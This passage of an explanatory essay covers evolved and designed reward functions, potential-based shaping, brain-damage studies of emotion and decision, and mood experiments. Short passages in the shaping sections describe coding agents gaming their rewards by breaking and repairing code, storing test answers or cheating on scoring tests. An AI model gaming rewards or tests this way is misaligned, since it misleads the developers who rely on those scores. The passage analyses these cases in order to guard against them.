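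In that experiment the researchers chose what the reward could depend on. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for rewards in the same world with fewer restrictions. A program bred reward functions over many generations, keeping those whose agents ate most. Using only hunger and thirst, it found a better reward than the exhaustive search had, because it was not limited to a fixed list of values. When Niekum added variables that were random noise, the search still came to exclude them and slowed down only a little.

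### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

An agent can achieve more of its designer's goal when it is rewarded for something else. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) attributes this to the agent's limits. An agent that could find the best possible plan for any reward would do best with the designer's goal as its reward. A different reward helps only an agent that cannot find the best plan, by helping it avoid mistakes it would otherwise make.

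Sorg tested this in the worm world, this time letting the agent see the worm but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was never more than eight planning steps away, so agents that planned eight or more steps ahead gained nothing from a reward for novelty. Agents that planned zero steps also gained nothing, because they moved at random whatever the reward. The gain was large for agents in between, and sometimes the reward for novelty helped as much as two extra steps of planning.

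A better reward only partly makes up for an agent's limitations. When Sorg hid the worm again, an agent with the novelty reward ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps, while an agent that remembered where it had already looked ate about 115 with no special reward. So an engineer who can fix the limitation should usually do that before changing the reward.

Sorg compares one of his rewards to anxiety. The agent's map had a dark room in the middle, where the agent could not sense which side of the room it was on. When rewarded only for food, it kept entering the room expecting to come out on the other side, but came out on the same side, and ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. Sorg then penalized it for being in places where its predictions kept failing. The agent walked around the room and ate about 90, almost as many as the best possible agent that stays out of the room. The same reward also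 worked in a different world, where a fan blew the agent off course. The agent ate 78 worms there, compared with 34 under the food reward.

If a reward makes up for a weakness, it can become a handicap once the weakness is gone. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or carry a worm across the grid and use it to catch a fish, worth 1. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. Agents that lived up to 25,000 steps had too little time to learn fishing and then benefit from it, so the best reward steered them to worms. For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it also made fish strongly unpleasant, so that the agent wouldn't waste time on them. At 26,000 steps, the best reward reversed and made worms unpleasant. Agents that made more random moves had to live longer before the best reward reversed.

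Suppose an agent inherits the reward that suits a life of 20,000 steps but lives for 50,000, or learns to fish in only 1,000 steps. It will avoid fish even though they are 25 times as valuable as worms. A stronger learner will avoid them more reliably, while a weak one might still catch some by mistake. Sorg did not run this exact test, but the result follows from the behavior each of the two rewards encourages. The same could happen to a company that penalizes its coding agent for changing more than one file at a time because an early version got lost in bigger changes. A later version could handle ten files at once, but training would still discourage it from doing so.

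The penalty for failed predictions is safer in this respect because it shrinks as the agent improves. An agent that learned to find its way through the dark room would predict well there and receive almost no penalty. The dislike of fish would not shrink in this way because it does not depend on the agent's ability. When a designer adds a reward to compensate for a weakness, it is therefore better to tie the reward to a measure of that weakness than to the behaviour that currently avoids it.

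Sorg takes a human example from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Many people stay afraid of a snake even after someone tells them it is harmless. For ancestors who couldn't reliably tell snakes apart, and who might die finding out, a fear that ignored such reassurance was useful. It is less useful to a person with a field guide. (A later section looks at modern environments that defeat evolved rewards.)

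### Why happiness might be relative

People get used to good fortune, and they compare themselves with their neighbours. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, argue that we should expect both habits if happiness is a measuring instrument with a limited range.

Their model has two constraints. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, because a brain can produce only so much of it. An animal also cannot tell two options apart if the happiness it expects from them is too similar. Either constraint alone would be harmless, but together they force a choice about which options the limited range of happiness should distinguish.

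For example, suppose an animal's happiness runs from 0 to 1, and the animal can't notice differences smaller than 0.1. It can gather fruit in two ways, which yield an average of 50 and 56 fruits a day, with a standard deviation of 5 due to luck. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 fruits, expected happiness differs by only 0.06 between the two methods, and the animal can't tell which is better. Suppose instead that happiness is 0 below 53 fruits and 1 above. The better method passes 53 on about 73% of days and the worse one on about 27%, so expected happiness differs by about 0.45, and the animal easily notices the difference.

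Rayo and Becker prove that a step like this is the best possible happiness function under their assumptions, but it works only if the step is in the right place. If a good season raises the yields to 80 and 86, both methods pass 53 almost every day, and the animal is equally content with either. The step has to move to about 83. The animal's own recent harvests are evidence of where the step should go, which would explain why people get used to success. Others' harvests are also evidence, which would explain envy. The model also predicts that a permanent rise in a neighbour's income bothers people less over time.

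Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolutionary Optimality of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, conclude that natural selection should favour animals that do not foresee their standard rising after a success. If an animal did foresee this, the success would seem less worth the effort. People who think about moving to California, for example, expect to be happier there, but people who live there are no happier than anyone else. A designer who copied the moving standard would face the same problem, because a good value function forecasts future reward. An agent that learned to predict its own habituation might stop putting effort into things that bring benefits later.

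These are arguments about an ideal end point, and neither paper simulates a learner. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, did so with the framework of Singh and colleagues. They gave agents the reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the reward from the task and Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of its action. The number ρ is an aspiration level, a standard that the designer sets. The second term therefore compares the outcome with what the agent expected, and the third compares it with what the agent aspires to. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and the aspiration level that brought the most task reward over a lifetime. The agents lived on a 7 × 7 grid with food worth 1, some poison, and some squares that were hard to leave. The table gives the average task reward for the best agent of each type:

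| World | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Aspiration helped most by making the agents explore. All value estimates started at zero. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square gives a reward of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so the agent values empty squares it has visited less than squares it has not. An agent with only the task reward values both equally and wanders.

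Optimistic starting estimates may be a simpler way to get this benefit. Sorg notes that adding a constant to every reward shifts all of a learner's values, and so acts like a change in its starting estimates. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, subtracting 0.9 from every reward is equivalent to starting every estimate at 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, which makes the learner optimistic about what it hasn't tried. Dubey and colleagues compared aspiration with optimism and concluded that aspiration does not reduce to optimism. But this calculation suggests that a fixed aspiration level should have the same effect as a high enough starting estimate, so the argument that aspiration adds something new is stronger when the level changes over time.

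An aspiration level also helps when food moves. An agent that sits at the food and receives a reward of 1 at every step learns to value that square at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With an aspiration level of 0.95, it receives only 0.05 per step, and the value settles at 5. If the food then disappears and the learning rate is 0.1, the first agent's estimate takes about 690 steps to fall by half and never quite reaches zero. The second agent now receives −0.95 per step, so after 52 steps its estimate falls below zero, the value of an untried square, and it leaves to search elsewhere.

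The same rewards did harm in other settings. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, some agents with a fixed aspiration level developed an aversion to food. Eating sent them back to the starting area, which they had come to rate very low after many visits without reward. An agent next to the food might take three steps to reach it instead of one. Adding the expectation term fixed this, because the term adds reward when an agent expects a bad result and gets a neutral one. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also worked.

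When agents chose among ten nearly equally good options, aspiration brought no extra reward. It only made the agents "unhappy", in the narrow sense that f stayed low. When the options drifted constantly, a fixed aspiration level did worse than none (30,880 against 32,220), while one that rose steadily did best (34,609). In every case the researchers found the right level by trying many. An agent in a new environment would have to find it some other way, and Dubey and colleagues don't say how.

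Unlike Rayo and Becker, they also suggest that comparison would be useful whatever the agent's constraints. This seems too strong. Their own agents were seriously limited because they explored mainly by making random moves, and a better explorer needed less help. In a task with ten options of clearly different quality, a standard algorithm that gives extra credit to uncertain options earned 4,876, compared with 4,796 for the best agent with an aspiration level and 4,384 for an agent with the task reward alone.

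### From small worlds to real evolution

These simulations show that selection for fitness alone can favour rewards for curiosity or play, or penalties for thirst. This suggests that an evolved drive that does not serve fitness directly is not necessarily a mistake. A testable prediction is that inborn rewards should differ most from fitness where a species' learning is weakest.

It is much harder to conclude that curiosity in real animals evolved for this reason. Singh and colleagues included the novelty term because they had worked out that it would help, and they set the speed at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. Their search covered a grid of possible rewards, while natural selection changes existing animals a little at a time and can stop at a design that no small change improves. Niekum's breeding program is closer to evolution, but it started with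 the relevant variables among its inputs. The agents also didn't die, compete or raise young, and their "fitness" was a count of meals, which is only a proxy for reproductive success.

The specific reward values in these models will not transfer to AI systems. A thirst penalty of 0.04 is right for one grid and one learning rule. The method transfers better, because an engineer can run the same kind of search for a software agent, with the developer's real goal in place of fitness. The search tunes the reward to that agent and those tasks, so the engineer should repeat it when either changes. The quality of the reward also depends on how the search measures success. If agents can cheat on the tests used to score them, the search will select rewards that encourage cheating.

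### When is a feeling of progress safe to reward?

The rewards above change the agent's ultimate goal, which makes them dangerous. Designers who use reward shaping usually don't want to change the goal, but they can do so by accident. Sorg describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm gave a learner riding a simulated bicycle a small bonus for moving towards its destination. Without a matching penalty for moving away, the bicycle went in circles.

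Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Their theorem is that this extra reward never changes which policy is best, whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ.

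To see why, add up the bonuses along a path from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ and so on. The first step gives γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by γ, gives γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so does every later pair. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started and not on anything it did. (If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, or a leftover term will favour some endings over others.)

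Suppose the path to the far fruit tree has three places, A, B and C. From C the animal can either go on to the tree, eat 6 fruits and finish, or circle back to A. With γ = 0.9, going to the tree is worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86 at A, and circling is worth nothing. The designer tries two bonuses. The plain one gives a reward of 2 for every arrival at B. The other uses the potentials Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 2, Φ(C) = 4 and Φ(tree) = 0.

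| | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 |
| C to the tree | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Value at A of circling forever | 7.38 | 0 |
| Value at A of going to the tree, fruit included | 6.86 | 4.86 |

With the plain bonus, one lap is worth 2, and endless laps are worth 2/(1 − 0.9³) = 7.38. That is more than the tree is worth, so the animal circles forever and never eats. With the potential-based bonus, one lap is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.81 × 4 = 0. The animal still gets bonuses for its first two steps, long before it reaches any fruit, but the penalty on the third step of the lap cancels them.

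Rewarding a feeling of progress is therefore safe if losing ground is penalized as much as gaining it is rewarded. For a coding agent, the potential could be the number of tests that currently pass. An agent that broke a working function and repaired it would then gain nothing over one that did nothing. If it received a bonus for each repair instead, it could keep breaking and repairing the function to collect more reward. Frustration and disappointment may be useful to an agent because one that enjoyed its advances but did not mind its setbacks would have a reason to keep undoing and redoing its work.

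The prediction error from the first section, r + γV′ − V, has the same form, with the value estimate V as the potential. An agent rewarded by how much its prospects improve would favour the same plans as one rewarded by r, as long as it loses exactly as much on leaving a situation as it gained on arriving. If the agent revises V in between, the two amounts no longer match, and it may favour different plans.

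This safety limits what a potential-based bonus can do. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for many learners, such a bonus has the same effect as better starting estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. The agent in the worm world needed a preference for novelty throughout its life because its model was always wrong, and no potential-based bonus could have supplied that. An engineer with a capable agent can use a potential-based bonus and lose little, but a badly limited agent may need a reward that changes the goal, despite the risk that the reward remains after it stops being useful.

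The theorem also guarantees only that the bonus preserves whatever behavior was optimal under the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. An agent that can earn 1 by storing the test answers can still do so after the designer adds a potential-based bonus. Stored answers make more tests pass, so the bonus for progress would lead the agent to this exploit sooner.

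## Decisions after damage to emotional brain areas

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever wondered what this meant for AI agents. Researchers have argued for decades about exactly what brain damage like this man's takes away.

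### Sutskever's claim

Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function, or learned forecast of reward. When Patel asked what emotion corresponds to in machine learning, Sutskever answered that it "should be some kind of a value function thing". A little later, Sutskever made the weaker claim that perhaps "the value function of humans is modulated by emotions in some important way" that evolution built in. Emotions would then only adjust value estimates, whereas his first answer treated them as the estimates themselves.

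Sutskever was interested in tasks where reward comes late. With a value function, an agent that spends a thousand steps on an unpromising approach to a programming problem could learn from the mistake before anyone grades the program, just as a chess player can learn from losing a piece before the game ends.

Sutskever said that value functions did not play a prominent part in AI training at the time. He expected this to change, though he thought an agent could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly. He also thought a model might pick up from its training on human text whatever the patient lacked, but he was not sure.

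### Elliot

Sutskever did not name the patient and thought the cause was a stroke or an accident. The case closely resembles that of Elliot, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio made famous in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Medical papers call him EVR. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation left him with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

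Elliot still did well on intelligence tests afterwards, but he could not keep a job. When he had to sort a client's papers, he might spend the afternoon deciding whether to arrange them by date or by size. Choosing a restaurant could take hours, because he compared menus and seating plans and drove to each place to see how busy it was. Yet he put his savings into a risky business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He told Damasio that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. In the laboratory he could list many ways to handle a social problem, but then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

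*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary, questions whether the man had lost all emotion and whether the damage had spared the rest of his thinking.

Experiments on similar patients largely settle the first doubt. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) reports measurements of skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to loud noises and deep breaths. Unlike healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere, they did not respond to pictures of disasters or mutilated bodies. So they had kept some emotional reactions and mainly lost those that depend on what a scene means.

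The second doubt is harder to answer. These patients score normally on standard tests of memory, language and attention, but those tests do not cover everything a good decision requires.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio proposed that the ventromedial cortex stores links between kinds of situation and the bodily states that accompanied them in the past. When a person considers a similar option, the link brings back the bodily state. Either the body itself changes, for example with a tightening stomach, or the brain only imitates the change. This state, called a somatic marker, tags the option as good or bad. The person may notice it as a gut feeling or not notice it.

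A marker saves time by removing options from consideration. If a person has ten options with ten possible outcomes each, there are 100 combinations to consider. If bad feelings rule out eight of the options, only 20 combinations remain. Without markers, Damasio argued, all options look about equally good and the person has to reason through every one, as Elliot did with restaurants. Damasio also attributed random, impulsive choices to the loss of markers, and such choices might explain the bankruptcy.

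Damasio's markers narrow the options at the moment of decision, while the value function in Sutskever's example is meant to let an agent learn sooner from a long task. A chess program can use one value function for both, but evidence that emotion helps people choose isn't evidence that it helps them learn. Elliot's trouble choosing restaurants is weak evidence about emotion's role in learning, because he had done most of his learning before the operation.

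Damage in infancy is more informative about learning than damage in adulthood. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (1999), Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. They behaved much like patients injured as adults, but had also failed to learn many of the social rules those patients can still recite. This is what we would expect if emotional signals help people learn such rules. But the study described only two cases, and early brain damage can disrupt development in many ways.

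### The Iowa Gambling Task

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game that detected the patients' problem, which standard tests had missed. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and picks cards from four decks. Every card wins some money, and some cards also carry a loss. The game stops after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this in advance.

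| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, $250 in total | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Forty-four healthy people tried all the decks and came to prefer C and D about halfway through. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing mainly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

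The group then measured skin conductance during the game. In the few seconds before choosing from a bad deck, healthy players began to sweat slightly, and this response grew as the game went on. The patients showed no such response before a choice, but they responded normally after losing money.

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, which the Iowa group published in 1997, made the stronger claim that people start to choose well before they know which choices are good. The researchers periodically asked ten healthy players and six patients what they knew about the game. The healthy players began to sweat before bad choices and to prefer the good decks before they had a hunch about the decks, which came by around card 50. Seven of them could explain the game by around card 80, and the other three never could but still played well. Three patients worked out which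 decks were bad but kept choosing them.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions had been too vague. "Tell me all you know" gives players little reason to mention ideas they are still unsure about. They had 20 students play the game with the original questions and another 20 play it with much more specific ones, such as how much each deck wins, how often it loses and how large the losses are. They could use the specific answers to calculate how much a player should expect to win or lose per card. For example, a player who thinks deck B wins $100 a card and loses $1,250 on one card in ten should expect $100 − 0.1 × $1,250 = −$25 per card.

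At every interruption, starting after card 20, most players' answers favoured one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Players identified the good decks more reliably in their answers than in their choices. Maia and McClelland (2005) added that by card 50 at least 80% of the players knew that the $50 decks were better. Healthy players might therefore sweat before a bad card because they already know it is risky.

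The sweating may not even mean that a deck is bad. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable payoffs. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the game so that the good decks varied most. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. Damasio's group replied that the response could mark a good feeling in one game and a bad feeling in the other. That is possible, but then sweating alone can't guide the choice, because the player needs some other signal to know whether the feeling is good or bad.

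In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that their hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, and never required players to be ignorant of which decks were bad. They also noted that Maia and McClelland had not measured skin conductance, and asked why, if knowledge causes sweating, patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat. Maia and McClelland's answer was that the damage could have cut the connections from knowledge to both sweating and action.

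The 1997 experiment is therefore poor evidence that emotions guide choices unconsciously. The more important question for an engineer is why patients who know which decks are better still choose from the others.

### Trouble reversing a first impression

Decks A and B look good at first. Deck B pays $100 a card for at least eight cards before its first loss, so a player who draws eight cards from it early on is $800 ahead, compared with $400 after eight winning cards from deck D. To do well, the player has to stop choosing the decks that looked best at first.

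Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, concluded that difficulty with this kind of reversal largely explains the ventromedial patients' poor play. They also used a version of the game with the same cards in a different order, so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start. According to Maia and McClelland, the patients then played about as well as healthy people. If they lacked the markers that identify bad decks, they should have failed this version too. (With so few patients, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.)

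Simpler tasks give similar results. In an experiment by Rolls and colleagues, patients learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone, and then the researchers reversed the rule. Patients with damage in the lower frontal lobe could report that the rule had changed but kept responding in the old way. Those who had the most trouble with the task also tended to struggle most in daily life.

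Bechara and colleagues replied that reversing a habit requires a stop signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They also pointed out that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. They cited a model by Stout in which the latest outcome influences the patients' choices too much.

The learning rule from the first section shows how this could happen. If a learner with a learning rate of 0.25 starts with an estimate of zero for deck B, eight wins of $100 bring the estimate to about $90. A card that wins $100 and loses $1,250 lowers it to about −$220, and one more win raises it only to −$140. It would take seven wins in a row after the loss to bring the estimate back above the $50 that a good deck usually pays. A learner with a learning rate of 1 remembers only the last card. Its estimate falls to −$1,150 after the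 loss, but a single win returns it to $100, and deck B looks like the best deck again.

On this reading, the damage changes one of the learner's settings, while its rewards can stay the same. This doesn't explain why some patients can still say that the deck is bad, unless they use different estimates when speaking and choosing.

Maia and McClelland doubted that the stop signal has to pass through the body. The ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, and damage to the connected part of the striatum also impairs reversal. A signal along this route would be faster and less noisy than one that travels to the gut and back. They argued that none of the evidence requires somatic markers, but did not claim to have disproved them.

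### Few patients, large injuries

The original study had only six patients, and damage from a tumour or stroke can cross the borders between brain areas. Maia and McClelland note that ventromedial injuries span nearly a dozen areas, so emotional responses and reversal learning may be impaired together only because they depend on neighbouring areas. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* notes that healthy players also vary a good deal in how they play. This variation makes small groups harder to compare.

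A larger study, Glascher et al. (2012), supports the link between the ventromedial area and the gambling task. It compared the location of damage with test scores in 344 patients, 165 of whom had frontal lobe damage. Poor scores on the gambling task were associated with damage in the ventromedial and neighbouring areas, while poor scores on tests of mental control were associated mainly with damage further up and to the side. But Fellows and Farah found that patients with damage in the upper, outer part of the frontal lobe also do badly on the gambling task. Bechara and colleagues agree, and attribute this partly to poor working memory.

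Other experiments involve no learning or gambling. Patients with ventromedial damage choose less consistently between simple things such as foods and colours. They are more likely than other people to prefer an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and then a cherry to an apple. A person whose values for the three fruits stayed the same would never do this. Henri-Bhargava et al. (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*, found that such patients made simple value judgements as quickly as other people, but less accurately. This damage therefore does not generally cause hours of indecision over socks. Elliot may have been slow mainly when a choice had many aspects to compare and no natural place to stop.

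### Fear without the amygdala

The amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, helps trigger the bodily responses Damasio had in mind. In *Different Contributions of the Human Amygdala and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex to Decision-Making* (1999), the Iowa group found that patients with damage to both amygdalae also played the card game badly. These patients did not sweat before bad choices. Unlike the ventromedial patients, they also did not sweat after wins and losses.

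The best-known amygdala patient is S.M., a woman who lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease. For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a pet shop with snakes and spiders. She had said she hated both, but she held a snake for more than three minutes and repeatedly asked to touch more dangerous ones. A haunted house and frightening films did not scare her either. In everyday life, people had threatened her with a knife and with a gun. She could say what was dangerous, but this knowledge did little to keep her away from it.

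An earlier experiment separated factual knowledge from bodily response more cleanly. The Iowa researchers showed S.M. coloured slides and followed one colour with a very loud horn. She could report which colour came before the horn, but she did not begin to sweat when she saw it. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for remembering facts and events, began to sweat at that colour but could not report which colour came before the horn.

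In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues had S.M. and two other patients without working amygdalae breathe air with 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation, and all three panicked. The amygdala seems to be needed for alarm about outside threats such as snakes, but at least one alarm from inside the body can work without it. Simon also listed outside threats and signals from inside the body as separate sources of interruption.

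Amygdala damage can also make losses count less. Most people refuse a coin flip that wins $30 or loses $20, although it gains $5 on average. They act as if losses counted about twice as much as gains, which makes the flip worth (30 − 40)/2 = −5. In *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion*, De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs (2010) found that two patients with amygdala damage showed almost none of this extra dislike of losses. They still responded normally to how much a gamble paid on average and how risky it was.

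### Reward, value estimate or neither

Patients with ventromedial damage don't fit the idea that emotion is the reward itself. They react to losing money and leave a deck after a loss. Damasio reports that they still played badly in a version of the game where the losses come first and the rewards are unpredictable, so a simple craving for large wins does not explain their choices.

A faulty value estimate fits these patients better than a faulty reward. They lack the response that normally comes before a bad choice, they are slow to give up an old favourite, and their preferences are inconsistent. But some can say which decks are bad, so they have at least one accurate estimate that fails to guide their choices. This supports Sutskever's second version, in which emotion adjusts the value function or helps to apply it, more than his first. The amygdala cases are closer to reward, because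 the two patients who gambled had normal sensitivity to the odds but gave losses less weight. S.M.'s behaviour with the snake fits either reading, since she may not have predicted harm or may not have found the prospect unpleasant.

Sutskever also thought emotions might be simple enough for people to map out. The map would probably need several parts, because different injuries in these patients remove anticipation, the dislike of losses and the fear of snakes while sparing panic.

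Sutskever most wanted a value function to evaluate a long chain of steps before the final grade arrives, and none of these experiments tests that. In the card game, every card brings its full win or loss at once. Maia and McClelland used this to argue against the Iowa group's early view that the patients ignored the future, since even a player who cared only about the next card would do better with the good decks. Elliot's failure to organize a working day comes closer to what Sutskever wanted, but it is an observation of one man whose injury may have affected several abilities.

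The case for intermediate evaluation on long tasks rests on the mathematics of learning from late reward and does not depend on Elliot's case. Nor does such evaluation require emotion, since a chess program can learn that losing a queen is bad from a count of the pieces alone. The practical difficulty is making the evaluations accurate. Patel mentioned that the developers of the language model DeepSeek R1 found it hard to predict the final result from a half-finished solution, partly because a model can have a wrong idea, go back and correct it. Sutskever thought that deep learning would overcome this. To help, an emotion-like signal would have to improve these predictions or the agent's use of them.

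Emotional signals can also make decisions worse, as Bechara and colleagues acknowledge. In one investment game, players could stake $1 on a coin flip that returned either $2.50 or nothing. The bet returned $1.25 on average, so players should have taken it every time. Healthy players became more cautious after winning or losing a round, while patients with damage in emotional brain areas reacted less to the previous round and earned more. This is hard to reconcile with Stout's model, in which patients react too strongly to the latest card, unless the effect depends on the task or on which area is damaged.

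Some patients could name the bad decks and still chose from them. An AI agent could likewise identify the best action and not take it, so a test has to check what the agent chooses as well as what it says.

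## Experiments on mood and learning, in health and in mood disorders

Brain damage permanently removes emotional responses and often affects other abilities. In healthy people, researchers can change mood for a few minutes with an unexpected win or loss and test whether this affects what people learn and choose. The models they use to explain the results are simple enough to implement in an artificial agent.

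### Happiness from one gamble to the next

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, people moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, and the researchers converted its position to a score from 0 to 100. On average, people's money grew from £20 to £28.51, but their happiness did not increase. It averaged 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

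The researchers explained the ratings with this equation:

Happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ λᵏ CR + w₂ Σ λᵏ EV + w₃ Σ λᵏ RPE

CR is a sure reward the person chose, EV is the expected value (average payoff) of a gamble the person chose, and RPE is the prediction error when the gamble paid out. Each sum runs over past trials, and k is how many trials ago the event happened. The forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count less. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline, and the other weights measure how strongly each kind of event affects them.

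The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8% (0.61⁵) of the effect of £1 won just now. All three weights were positive, and prediction errors had more weight than expected values. Suppose a person has w₂ = 5 and w₃ = 8 points of happiness per pound. A gamble between £2 and nothing has an expected value of £1, so winning adds 5 × 1 + 8 × 1 = 13 points, and losing takes away 3. If the gamble is between £2 and £1, the expected value is £1.50, and winning the same £2 adds only 5 × 1.5 + 8 × 0.5 = 11.5 points.

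Rutledge and colleagues concluded that happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, not how well they are going. Their equation supports a slightly weaker claim, because sure rewards and expected values also raise happiness. A person who keeps getting good offers should therefore stay happier than one who keeps getting poor ones. But the effect levels off quickly. A sure £1 on every trial never adds more than 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6, times what a single £1 adds, however rich the person becomes.

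Further experiments replicated the result. It appeared in 22 people who could see their total earnings throughout, so it did not arise just because people lost track of their money. It also appeared in 18,420 unpaid phone users who played a shorter version for points. When the researchers divided the phone users into 92 groups of 200, all three weights were positive in every group.

These tasks required no learning, because people could see what each gamble might pay. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020) used a task in which people had to learn how likely each option was to win, while the size of the prize varied at random. Their happiness followed surprises about whether they won, which helped them predict later trials, but not surprises about the size of the prize, which didn't. So surprises may affect happiness mainly when people can learn from them.

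An artificial agent with a signal like this would detect when its last few steps had gone worse than expected, but not whether the whole task was going well, because most events would stop affecting the signal within ten steps.

### A lucky draw and later choices

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, tested whether mood affects how people respond to rewards, as well as the reverse. Fifty-six people played slot machines that paid 25 cents with different probabilities, and learned by trial and error which machines paid more often. Each person then won or lost $7 in a wheel of fortune draw. They played two more games with new machines, and finally chose between machines with similar odds, one from before the draw and one from after.

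If a good mood makes rewards seem larger, people who won $7 in the draw should prefer the machines they played after it, and people who lost $7 should prefer the ones they played before it. Only people who scored high on a questionnaire about unstable mood showed this pattern. The draw did not bias anyone's estimates of how often the machines paid, which suggests that it changed how good a win seemed. Brain scans were consistent with this. In people with less stable moods, the striatum, a region that responds to prediction errors, responded more strongly to the 25-cent rewards after they won the draw and more weakly after they lost it.

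The evidence for the effect on choices is not strong. Eldar and Niv found it in 30 people outside the scanner and again in 26 people inside it, but each result was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.05).

A later experiment adds some support. In *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2020) gave healthy volunteers either the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo for a week. Each volunteer won one draw and lost another, with £7 to £9 at stake in each. Taken together, the 62 volunteers in this analysis preferred pictures they had learned about in a better mood. The drug strengthened the effect of winning but not of losing. Because half of the volunteers were taking the drug, the experiment does not cleanly replicate the original finding in untreated people.

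The drug did not change how happy the volunteers felt after the draw or how well they learned. Michely and colleagues suggest that the drug makes good experiences count for more when a person is already in a good mood, so that mood improves gradually. This could help explain why antidepressants take time to work, but the study gave the drug to healthy people for a week, so it can't show that the same thing happens in depression.

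Other experiments found no effect of mood on how well people learned. In *What is in the feedback?* (2015), people put in a sad mood learned which options paid best as well as happy or neutral people did. In two studies reported in *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* (2024), winning or losing a wheel draw changed people's moods for the rest of the learning session but did not change how often they chose the better option. Differences in their preferences appeared 24 and 48 hours later. Mood may therefore affect how people value what they remember more than how well they learn.

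In all the wheel experiments, the draw had nothing to do with the machines or pictures, so a person who preferred one because of a lucky draw had learned something false. A theory that mood is useful has to explain why people would make this mistake.

### Why a biased reward could help

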